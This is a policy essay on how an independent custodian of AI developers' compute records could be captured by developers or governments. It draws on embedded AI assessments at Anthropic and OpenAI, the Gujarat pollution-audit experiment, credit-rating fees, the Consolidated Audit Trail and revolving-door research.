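Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who reports having audited around 30 AI companies, thinks auditors mainly need access to people, not more documents. He told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none. An engineer can explain in ten minutes why a job used a certain dataset, while a reviewer might take days to work that out from the code.

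Those conversations can also lead to what James Kwak, writing about financial regulators in a chapter of *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), called cultural capture, in which an overseer comes to share an industry's outlook without receiving anything in return. Kwak argued that officials more readily accept the views of people they identify with, people whose status they admire and people they know socially. A reviewer who wants the respect of famous researchers may feel foolish asking whether their safety project is really a safety project. The conditions in the previous section would not cover this case, because they weigh a benefit against a penalty and the reviewer receives no bribe.

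Chiodo sees the danger too, and describes auditors who get a desk and a badge, join staff for drinks on Fridays, and then find it hard to criticise people who are almost their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that placing auditors alongside employees was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, applies this objection to METR by quoting its own disclosures. METR has said that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic under the independence rules for accountants.

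Social ties show that cultural capture could happen, but the evidence for whether it has happened is in what the assessors conclude. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A thoroughly captured assessor would have been unlikely to publish that disagreement. However, a single disagreement is weak evidence, and friendship might soften a finding rather than remove it.

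A custodian could test itself for cultural capture by giving a random set of jobs to reviewers who have never met the developer's staff and comparing their labels with the usual team's. If the usual team sided with the developer noticeably more often, that would be a warning but not proof, because the usual team may understand the work better.

### What policy experts report

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts on US AI policy about how the industry influences it. These are the channels that came up most often:

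| Channel of influence | Experts who named it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 |
| Advocacy | 13 |
| Academic capture (influence over researchers) | 10 |
| Information management | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 |
| Media capture | 7 |

Information management, which roughly means controlling what policymakers learn, is the channel of capture closest to the problems with a compute log. About half of the experts named it, and fewer named status.

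The counts show how many experts mentioned a channel, not how often companies use it or how well it works. Agenda-setting and advocacy take place partly in public, so experts may mention them more because they see them more. An expert is less likely to notice that an official has quietly adopted a company's outlook, and the official may not notice either. With only 17 experts, the difference between 9 and 7 mentions means little. The experts were also discussing policymaking, and none had seen a compute custodian at work. The study is a reason to take these channels seriously, but it doesn't show how likely a custodian is to be captured through any of them.

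### What a 6% error would mean

Dean and Larsen do not think their basic method could verify a slowdown, because companies would then be under great pressure to find ways around it. Their estimate of about 6% error assumes that auditors add further measures to the basic method and that logging covers all of the company's workloads. Even with better reporting rules, they expect some risk that executives will lie or that staff will conspire without the leadership's knowledge. They based the 6% estimate on reasoning about a proposed scheme, and a trial audit could produce a very different figure.

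The consequences depend on what the 6% is a percentage of. If it means six percentage points of a company's total compute, the 66% share for capabilities work in the worked example could be anywhere from 60% to 72%. A reader would draw much the same conclusion at either end. But under a 15% cap, a company that reported 15% could be using 21%, two-fifths more than the limit. If the 6% is a share of the capabilities figure itself, the true value would be at most about 15.9%, and the cap would still be a meaningful limit. A mandate that includes an error limit should specify which meaning applies.

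If the developer settles the borderline cases, most of the mistakes will probably favour the developer. Random mistakes would partly cancel out over a year of fortnightly reports, but mistakes that favour one side won't, so the 26 reports together will be no more accurate than one.

### Who controls what an assessor can publish

Two developers recently agreed to let outsiders examine internal material. These outsiders mostly study models and safety practices, and none is a compute custodian, but their contracts are the best current evidence of the terms a developer will accept from someone who reads its records.

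Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, announced that the company was giving a METR team "employee-like access". Six people received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. The company can require redactions, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in September that it could not redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable.

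METR had been working at Anthropic since August. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) estimates that the work took about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, with some fifteen interviews and access to internal data, including training compute. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, say that Anthropic had used its right to redact, and list important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

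The public could therefore read METR's judgement but could not check much of it. Redaction does not always prevent so much checking. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text.

A company can also shape the public record by choosing which true statements to publish. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, though it added that the true factor might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private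 figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Nothing in the public version was false, but its readers could not tell how close the company was to a factor of two. Similarly, someone told only that a developer was "below the cap" could not tell how close it was to the cap.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

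Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access. It may ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may say publicly which requests OpenAI declined and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions, but it cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings.

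The restriction on internal models would seriously limit compute records, because research on new capabilities largely involves unreleased models. Anthropic's redaction right raises a similar problem, since the company lists compute among the information it considers commercially sensitive. If a custodian accepted either company's terms as they stand, the developer could withhold the figures the custodian was set up to verify. The mandate would have to name a minimum set of figures that no developer can redact.

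Access can also shrink after both sides have signed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but safety researchers said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the programme fell far short of that. Transluce says its access is not comparable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six of its staff would spend four months assessing models throughout training, evaluation and internal use. By early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, was complaining that OpenAI had reduced this to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called that a mischaracterisation, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026). Apollo had secured the right to explain the limits of its work in public, and outsiders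 learned of the dispute within weeks.

### Checking the log from outside

A custodian could check the developer's log against cloud bills, a count of chips, and electricity use, rather than rely entirely on the log.

| Source | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud bills | How many chips a developer rented, and for how long | Chips the developer owns; rented chips that sat unused; the purpose of the work |
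| Chip inventory | The most chip-hours the developer could have used | Chips missing from the inventory; how busy the listed chips were |
| Power use | Whether supposedly idle chips were working | Small discrepancies; the purpose of the work |

Suppose an inspector counts 100,000 identical chips. Over two weeks, those chips could provide at most 33.6 million chip-hours. If the developer's log adds up to 31.2 million, the missing 2.4 million (about 7%) should be idle time. Now suppose the developer also rents 5,000 chips from a cloud provider and leaves them out of the log. The inventory check still balances, although the log omits up to 1.7 million chip-hours. The provider's bills would reveal the rented chips, provided that the custodian knows which provider to ask and the provider answers honestly.

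Electricity use could help test the idle figure. Assume, again with invented numbers, that a working chip and its cooling draw 1,000 watts and an idle one draws 200. With 7,000 of the 100,000 chips idle, the site would use 94.4 megawatts. With every chip working, it would use 100 megawatts, about 6% more. A good meter can easily measure that difference, but its cause is harder to identify, because chips draw different amounts of power for different kinds of work and a hot week raises the cooling load. If ordinary variation is also around 6%, the custodian can't tell whether the developer has understated its use. In a shared building, other customers' machines would add to the uncertainty.

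These checks work best together, because a false total would have to match all three. They are weaker if every figure passes through the developer, so the custodian should get bills from the provider, meter readings from the utility and, where possible, sales figures from the chip maker.

Outside checks cannot settle a dispute over how an experiment is labelled. A safety experiment and a capabilities experiment can run on the same chips for the same time, at the same cost and with similar power use. To tell them apart, the custodian has to rely on the code, the data and the people who wrote them, which again exposes it to information capture and cultural capture. If outside checks made it harder to hide chips, developers would have more reason to argue over labels.

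Better tools may eventually confirm what a chip has computed without exposing the developer's secrets. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concluded that countries could verify compliance with rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme would combine special-purpose hardware in the data centres with a separate facility for running private computations, which both sides had verified. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a December survey by a self-described non-expert, found that the tools were still not ready to deploy and that a treaty signed today would probably have to rely on inspectors and satellites.

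Even perfect tools would cover only the data centres that the custodian knows about. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft on verification between rival states, does not cover undisclosed data centres, though it describes them as a very important problem with solutions that look more political than technical. To find these sites, a custodian would need to trace chips from the factory onwards, using records that belong to chip makers and their customers.

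## Who chooses and pays the custodian

A developer that hires its own auditor can win leniency without offering a bribe, because the developer decides whether to renew the contract. An auditor who reports a finding that embarrasses the developer may lose next year's fee, and other companies may avoid hiring that auditor too. Unlike a dinner or the hope of a job, a renewed contract pays in cash, so the auditor gets nearly all of its value.

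Letting a developer choose its auditor can distort the record even if every auditor is honest. Suppose the law caps capabilities work at 15% of compute, and three auditors, each judging the borderline jobs in good faith, would put a company's share at 14%, 15.5% and 17%. A company that knows how each auditor judges such jobs will hire the first, and the record will show that it complied with the cap.

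Developers could gain this kind of influence by choosing the auditors who check the records or by funding the custodian. The best evidence on the choice of auditors comes from factories in India.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to file a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires and pays the auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollution, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could decertify those that filed false reports. No firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row.

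*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these safeguards achieved little. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Auditors evidently skipped some of the measurements. The regulator considered the reports unreliable and barely reviewed them.

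Working with the regulator, the researchers studied all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They chose 233 at random for a new system in 2009 and 2010 and left 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

- **Random assignment.** The researchers assigned each plant an auditor, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- **Central payment.** Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a common pool, enough to cover the work and usually leave a small profit.
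- **Back-checks.** Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning the plant, typically about ten days after the audit visit.
- **Incentive pay.** In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average stayed at 45,000.

The researchers scored accuracy by subtracting the back-check reading from the auditor's reading for each pollutant and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the back-check readings varied. They then averaged the results. A score of zero meant the auditor matched the back-checks.

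Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants under the old system without warning the auditors. About 29% of the auditors' readings at these plants falsely showed a pollutant within the legal limit. The pattern was clearest for soot and dust from boilers, where auditors reported 93% of plants as compliant and placed 73% in a narrow band just under the limit. The colleges found 59% of plants over the limit and only 19% in that band.

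The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, or 23 percentage points. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more violations at the plants under the new rules, so better auditors joining the scheme cannot explain the whole improvement. When Duflo and colleagues compared these firms' readings with back-checks, the estimated gain in accuracy was smaller and no longer statistically significant, though the sample was also much smaller.

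About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution and among the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This is probably because more accurate records changed behaviour mainly where plants had reason to fear penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% where it exceeded the limit by less than half.

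Every plant in the new system got all the changes at once, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. The sample was too small to test them separately, and Duflo and colleagues doubted that some would work alone. Without checks, auditors could simply keep the higher pay or return it to the plant as a discount. Auditors who faced back-checks but were not randomly assigned would still want a reputation for leniency, so that plants would hire them again.

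Reported pollution from plants in the new system was already higher in the first year, before incentive pay began, so the other changes seem to have had their own effect. When incentive pay started, reported pollution rose by a further 0.257 standard deviations relative to the old system. But the researchers did not randomise the timing, so another change at the turn of the year could explain this rise. Auditors under the old system also reported more accurately after a recent back-check, which hints that the checks themselves mattered.

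The researchers estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of about $7,300, though they called these figures far from definitive. They also warned that back-checkers might begin to collude with auditors if the reform ran for longer than two years.

A custodian could copy most of the Gujarat system. It could choose each developer's auditor, pay the auditor from a common fund, and have a second team relabel a random fifth of the jobs without seeing the first team's labels. Rechecking would be easier than in Gujarat in one respect, because a stored log does not change between visits as a chimney's output does. But Gujarat's back-checkers measured the same pollutants as the auditors, with the same methods, whereas two honest reviewers can disagree about whether a job is capabilities work. Incentive pay would then reward auditors for agreeing with the second team,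 even if both had accepted the same misleading explanation from the developer.

The small number of companies is another difficulty. The experiment had 42 audit firms in its first year and hundreds of plants, so no single plant mattered much to an auditor. If only five developers need an audit, one of them may supply a fifth of the market's income. Random assignment also achieves less when only a few teams can read the logs. Duflo and colleagues suggested assigning auditors for more than a year when audits are complex and a client's books take time to learn. That might suit compute records, though it would also give the auditor more time to grow close to the developer's staff.

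### Changing who pays

Credit-rating agencies assess how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Standard & Poor's (S&P) used to charge the investors who read its ratings, but in July 1974 it began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Its rival Moody's had made the same change four years earlier, so researchers could compare the two.

*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's ratings were higher until S&P switched from charging investors to charging issuers. S&P's ratings then rose until the difference disappeared. Because Moody's rated the same bonds, a general change in the bond market is unlikely to explain the rise.

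S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a category on average. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this saved an issuer roughly 0.1 percentage points of interest, or $51,000 a year in 1974 money. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that probably brought in larger fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. We would expect this pattern if the fees caused the increase, but unlike Duflo and her colleagues, the researchers could not assign the payment systems at random.

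A custodian could look for the same pattern. If its auditors became more generous only towards the developers that paid the most, or only when a company was close to a cap, a general change in method would not explain the shift well.

The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) takes the opposite view and argues that charging issuers gives investors a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives. It notes that bonds with better ratings defaulted less often over ten years, even in the mortgage markets at the centre of the 2008 crisis. This suggests the ratings contained real information, but an agency can rank bonds correctly and still rate all of them too generously. A similar error would matter under a compute cap, where the amount of compute recorded is as important as the ranking.

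Charging the readers of a rating does not remove bias either. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Some investors must hold extra capital against poorly rated bonds, so a generous rating lets them hold a high-yield bond with less capital. A custodian paid by the government offices that use its records may likewise learn to please those offices instead of the developers.

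### Six companies, six choices of auditor

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, a company that trains and deploys advanced models should have four layers of oversight:

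1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that also assesses them.
4. An independent committee of the company's board, which receives reports from the teams and auditors and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

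The accord set no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that in early December the companies agreed on some with a White House task force. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

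The accord is voluntary and creates no legal duty, though it leaves open the possibility of writing its steps into law later. Trump called it "morally binding". He argued that the companies' own survival would be at stake if something went wrong and that they would police one another, according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson said the leaders would provide the oversight and transparency that people need. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described a system of internal risk reviews and outside audits, possibly with several layers.

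Anthropic's Dario Amodei was more cautious, saying in the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) that the technology had very real risks and that how to address them was still under discussion. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought the accord aimed to balance regulation with room for innovation, including in safety. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, doubted that anyone should put so much faith in self-policing. The companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to.

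The accord does not create a custodian, because its auditors will assess safety controls and have no stated duty to check how a company divides its compute. But it shows how developers might appoint the people who check a compute record if nobody else appoints them. On the main points, its reported terms are closer to Gujarat's old system than to the reformed one.

| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, reformed | White House accord, as reported |
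|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the auditor | The plant | Researchers, at random | The company |
| Who pays | The plant | A central pool | The company |
| Who receives the report | The plant and the regulator | The plant and the regulator | A committee of the company's board |
| Repeat checks by others | None routinely | 20% of readings | None announced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | Higher pay in the second year | None announced |
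| Penalty for a false report | Loss of certification | Loss of certification | None announced |

Even under Gujarat's old system, the report went to a regulator that could disqualify the auditor. Under the accord, discipline would have to come from the press, the market and the company's own directors.

The White House's argument from self-interest has some merit. An AI company that suffered a disaster after hiring a lax auditor could lose a great deal, and a well-known auditor has a reputation to protect. Duflo and colleagues thought that auditors in a concentrated market have better reasons to do good work, even when the companies they audit hire them. But they added that, judging by recent US history, this was not enough without regulatory oversight. Reputation protects compute records less than it protects safety, because a mislabelled research job causes no accident that would expose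 the auditor.

The accord is also faster than a law, which might take years, because six companies could have outside auditors in place three months after signing. The companies could improve the arrangement without a law by paying into a common fund and letting an outside body assign the auditors. That body could send a second auditor to repeat part of each audit. Nothing reported so far commits the companies to these changes.

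### The Consolidated Audit Trail

The largest comparable record system in the United States is the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), which tracks orders for shares and options from the customer's first instruction to the final trade or cancellation. Regulators use it to reconstruct market events and look for manipulation. In 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, ordered the exchanges to create the CAT, and it approved their plan in 2016.

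The database belongs to a company, not to the SEC. The exchanges and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokerage industry's self-regulator, own the company jointly and equally, according to the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment* (2026). Each owner is a member of the company and has a seat on the committee that runs it. The March 2026 order lists 27 members and, judging by their names, 21 belong to just four exchange groups: Cboe, Nasdaq, NYSE and MIAX. Brokers must report their trades and help pay for the system, but they are not members.

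Exchanges help govern the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a database that records trading on their own markets, and they propose the fees that other firms pay for it. The system cost $250 million a year by August 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Market Surveillance Tool in Jeopardy After Citadel Win* (2025). Its current fee depends on the number of shares in each trade. FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model* describes an equal split between the exchange or other self-regulator, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker. On a $250 million bill, brokers would pay about $167 million directly. If the exchanges could pass on their own third, brokers would pay the whole bill, and the exchanges that help set the budget would have little reason to keep it down.

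The American Securities Association, a trade group, and Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, challenged the SEC's 2023 approval of an earlier version of the fee. On 25 July 2025, the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit struck down that approval. By the SEC's account, the court objected that the SEC had not justified letting the exchanges pass their share on to brokers and had not used the system's actual costs in its economic analysis, but did not object to the per-share fee or to how it was divided. Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC’s 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025) notes that the ruling left the database intact.

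The database still nearly lost its funding. Its operator stopped sending invoices in November 2025 and warned that its members might refuse to lend it money once its reserve ran out. Citadel Securities asked the SEC to stop the operator from spending the fees it had already collected. Corso (2026) reports in *SEC Rejects Call To Halt Consolidated Audit Trail Spending* that the SEC declined to act immediately. In March 2026 the SEC approved a similar fee as a temporary measure, with a new provision on passing costs through, and barred the operator from billing brokers after 31 March 2028. The same two challengers went back to the Eleventh Circuit, and Berry and Coleman (2026) supported them in *Brief of the Cato Institute as Amicus Curiae in Support of Petitioners*.

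Groups worried about government surveillance joined the argument over fees. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market campaign group, calls the CAT one of the most intrusive surveillance programmes in finance in *Victory for liberty*. The New Civil Liberties Alliance objects in *In NCLA Amicus Win, Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC Order* (2025) that Congress never authorised the database, and calls its fees an unlegislated tax. Both groups had filed briefs in the first case. They could not get the court to close the database, but a ruling on its funding still put its future in doubt. A developer or civil liberties group that disliked a compute custodian could challenge its funding in the same way.

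The SEC answered some of the surveillance complaints in another early 2026 order with the same short title, which approved a plan from the exchanges and FINRA to collect less customer information in the database. Critics wanted further cuts. *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC intensifies calls* (Randall, 2026) reports that after a leak of SEC case files, the American Securities Association renewed its demand that the CAT drop details that identify small investors. The association argued that the inspector general's investigation of the leak proved that personal data remained at risk.

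The SEC is also reconsidering who should run the database. In April 2026, it used its *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) to invite comments, including on funding, for a review of the whole system that was already under way. Lyudvig (2026) reports in *SEC Eyes Direct Control of Consolidated Audit Trail* that by August the agency was considering direct control, after FINRA and SIFMA, the brokers' main trade association, called for changes to funding and oversight.

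Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) reports that in November the SEC formally proposed to take over the system from the exchanges and associations, which by then numbered 29, and to own and operate it with money from Congress. Exchanges and brokers would report directly to the SEC or a body it designates. FINRA, SIFMA, Citadel, Nasdaq, Cboe and another exchange, MEMX, had supported funding from Congress, and SIFMA (2026) has also backed the proposal. Comments are due by 25 January 2027, and the SEC has set no date for a final decision.

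The proposal would end the exchanges' control of the budget and eliminate brokers' fees. But it would also give custody of the records to an agency that uses them, and a recent data leak at that agency has strengthened the case against collecting names. The SEC already has access to the database, so its investigators might see little that is new. Because the SEC is a civil regulator, its control would not be security capture in the sense used here. For a compute custodian, though, the same change would remove the body that could refuse an improper request.

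Brokers and exchanges have a financial reason to support the plan because they would no longer have to pay. Developers might likewise welcome a government takeover of a compute custodian if they objected more to the fees than to government access to the records.

Direct SEC control would not necessarily end industry involvement either. SIFMA suggested that FINRA's subsidiary, FINRA CAT, could operate the system for the SEC, and Nasdaq and Cboe asked that all the self-regulators have equal access to the data. The operator would still have detailed knowledge that the SEC lacked.

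An earlier reform is easier to copy. In 2020 the SEC set four deadlines for building the database and reduced the amount that the exchanges and FINRA could recover from brokers if they missed a deadline. A government could apply the same rule to a custodian that developers helped to run, so that the developers paid more of the cost when the custodian fell behind on its checks.

### Four ways to fund a custodian

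Nobody has yet funded a compute custodian, so the comparison below draws on the cases above and on reasoning about who could withhold its funding.

| Source of money | Who gains most leverage |
|---|---|
| Fees from developers | Developers |
| Levy on chips or cloud use | Chip makers and cloud providers, to a lesser degree |
| Public budget | The government of the day, including its security agencies |
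| Philanthropy | The donor, and developers if the donor's wealth depends on them |

If five developers pay equal fees, any one of them could remove a fifth of the custodian's income by refusing to pay. In the invented example from earlier, a developer offered 25 for an omission and the penalty was 40, so a 62.5% chance of detection was enough to make the custodian refuse. If the developer can also threaten to withhold a fee worth 15, the custodian gains 40 by agreeing (the 25 offered plus the 15 fee), and even certain detection would only just deter it.

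Who pays the custodian matters less than who can withhold the money. If a law fixes the fee and a tax office collects it, a developer cannot withhold it on its own to punish the custodian. The developer could still go to court, as Citadel Securities did, so the custodian would need a reserve large enough to outlast a lawsuit. Gifts in kind, such as free use of a developer's models to analyse logs, need the same treatment as fees because the developer can stop them at any time.

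**A levy on chips or cloud use** would closely resemble the CAT's per-share fee, which also charges for activity. Suppose a custodian needs $50 million a year, and five developers each run the equivalent of a million H100 chips all year. Together they use 43.8 billion chip-hours, so a levy of about 0.11 cents per chip-hour would cover the budget. A developer that hid 5,000 chips for two weeks would save less than $2,000, so the levy would add almost no incentive to cheat.

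Another advantage of a levy on total compute is that the custodian would earn the same whether it classed a job as safety research or as capabilities work. If it received the levy directly, it would gain a little by finding hidden chips. However, its income would grow with the industry, which could make it reluctant to support limits on new data centres. Chip makers and cloud providers also have an interest in that growth, and they would lobby over the rate. The law would also have to settle in advance whether a cloud provider may pass the charge on to its customers. The SEC's 2023 order failed because of a similar gap.

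Collecting the levy when a company buys chips would give the custodian a second count of chips to compare with developers' logs. But the custodian's income would then rise and fall with chip sales, and it might depend on a single dominant supplier.

**Public budgets.** A custodian funded by taxpayers does not depend on payments from developers, but the government can cut its budget for refusing requests from government agencies. In the same example, an intelligence agency's offer and threat were together worth 15, and a 37.5% chance of detection was enough to protect the records. If the agency's allies in government can also threaten a budget cut worth 15, protecting the records requires a 75% chance of detection. The danger is greatest if the money comes from a defence or intelligence budget, because the people who want access may help decide the amount.

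Developers would keep some influence too, because they can lobby the legislators who vote on the budget. An appropriation fixed for several years would weaken both kinds of threat. Routing the money through a department with no use for the records would also help, although the rest of the government has some influence over every department.

**Philanthropy.** A foundation can act sooner than a legislature, so it may be the most realistic source of money for a pilot. Foundation funding would also give intelligence agencies no direct power over the budget. But a foundation whose endowment is largely invested in AI companies would have a financial interest in how the custodian treats those companies. A donor who wants AI development to slow down might have the opposite bias and prefer to fund a custodian that finds violations. If grants ran out, the custodian might accept free offices or security-cleared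 staff from an agency and come to depend on them.

A common fund with several contributors would reduce each one's power over the custodian, provided that the custodian could survive the loss of any one of them. A one-off endowment would reduce that power further, because the developers or governments that had paid in could no longer threaten to stop. At a 4% return, an endowment of $1.25 billion would yield $50 million a year. But contributors would also be unable to cut off a custodian that had become lazy or corrupt, so somebody else would need the power to replace its managers.

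## Staff who move between custodian, developers and intelligence agencies

A custodian with a secure budget still has to hire people who can read a training log. Most of those people work for developers, and some of those it hires will want to go back. Economists use the term "revolving door" for this movement of staff between an overseeing body and the organisations with a stake in its decisions. Staff would also move between the custodian and the intelligence agencies, which train many of the people who know how to defend a database against foreign spies.

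The evidence on such moves comes from comparable jobs: patent examiner, securities lawyer, credit analyst and bank regulator. Nearly all of it concerns moves into industry.

### Two rival predictions

An official who hopes to work for a company may go easy on it. In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (2014), deHaan, Koh and colleagues call this the "rent-seeking" hypothesis, and expect it to hold where companies hire former officials for their contacts and influence. Under the "human capital" hypothesis, companies hire them for their knowledge instead, so officials have a reason to master the rules and enforce them aggressively to show future employers what they can do.

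A reviewer at a custodian who might later work for a developer could feel pressure to be both strict and lenient. If she inspects the code for a large job labelled "safety research" and proves that it was capabilities work, she shows a skill that developers' compliance teams need. But the developer she caught may prefer to hire a colleague who let such jobs pass.

*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) discusses another possibility, called "regulatory schooling", in which officials may favour complicated rules because companies pay more for people who understand them. A custodian's staff could define a computing job so intricately that developers had to hire them to file a correct report.

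### Patents, lawsuits, ratings and banks

The clearest favouritism is at the US patent office. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, linked about a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them and the firms that later hired those examiners. Nearly all these employers were law firms that file patents for clients. Examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to firms that later hired them than to other firms, a difference of 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points. The office assigns applications more or less at random within each specialist group, so examiners could not have produced this result by choosing a favoured firm's best applications.

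They also favoured other firms in the same postal area as their eventual employer, by about 5 percentage points in the analysis with the most controls. This suggests that they were staying on good terms with several firms that might hire them.

Two results count against the explanation that examiners approve a firm's applications and later join it simply because they like the firm. The favouritism was weaker in years when firms were hiring few examiners. Examiners who later left for law firms also favoured firms near their old universities, where they were more likely to end up working, while examiners who stayed at the office did not. The extra patents seem to have been worse, since later patents cited those granted to an examiner's future employer 21% to 27% less often. Tabakovic and Wollmann stress that a tacit understanding could produce the same pattern without an explicit deal.

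Lawyers at the SEC behaved differently. deHaan and colleagues followed 336 of its trial lawyers through 284 civil cases over false accounting, brought between 1990 and 2007. About 31% left for private law firms. In cases with damages, these lawyers won larger sums than colleagues who stayed or went elsewhere, but they were no more likely to charge the chief executive or refer the case for criminal prosecution.

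The difference was larger for lawyers who joined firms that specialise in defending clients against the SEC. Compared with joining a firm in the middle of the scale of specialisation, joining one at the 75th percentile was associated with 28% higher damages, a 6.8% higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4% higher likelihood of charges against the chief executive. Some outcomes, however, were weaker when these lawyers worked in Washington, close to senior SEC officials, or joined firms with many former SEC staff. Contacts are probably most valuable in both situations, so these exceptions fit the rent-seeking hypothesis.

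Evidence on credit analysts supports both predictions. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving Doors on Wall Street*, studied analysts who left rating agencies for companies they had rated, using other agencies' ratings as a benchmark. Before leaving, the analysts inflated their future employers' ratings but not those of other companies. Tabakovic and Wollmann call the effect modest, at about 10% of a standard deviation in the ratings.

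Kempf (2019), in *The Job Rating Game*, examined 245 analysts at Moody's and 24,406 ratings they gave to securitised debt (bonds backed by pools of loans) between 2000 and 2009. A separate team at Moody's later corrected the ratings, and Kempf used the corrections to measure each analyst's accuracy. About 27% of the analysts went on to join a prestigious investment bank whose deals Moody's rated. Analysts who were one standard deviation more accurate than their peers were 78% more likely to get such a job.

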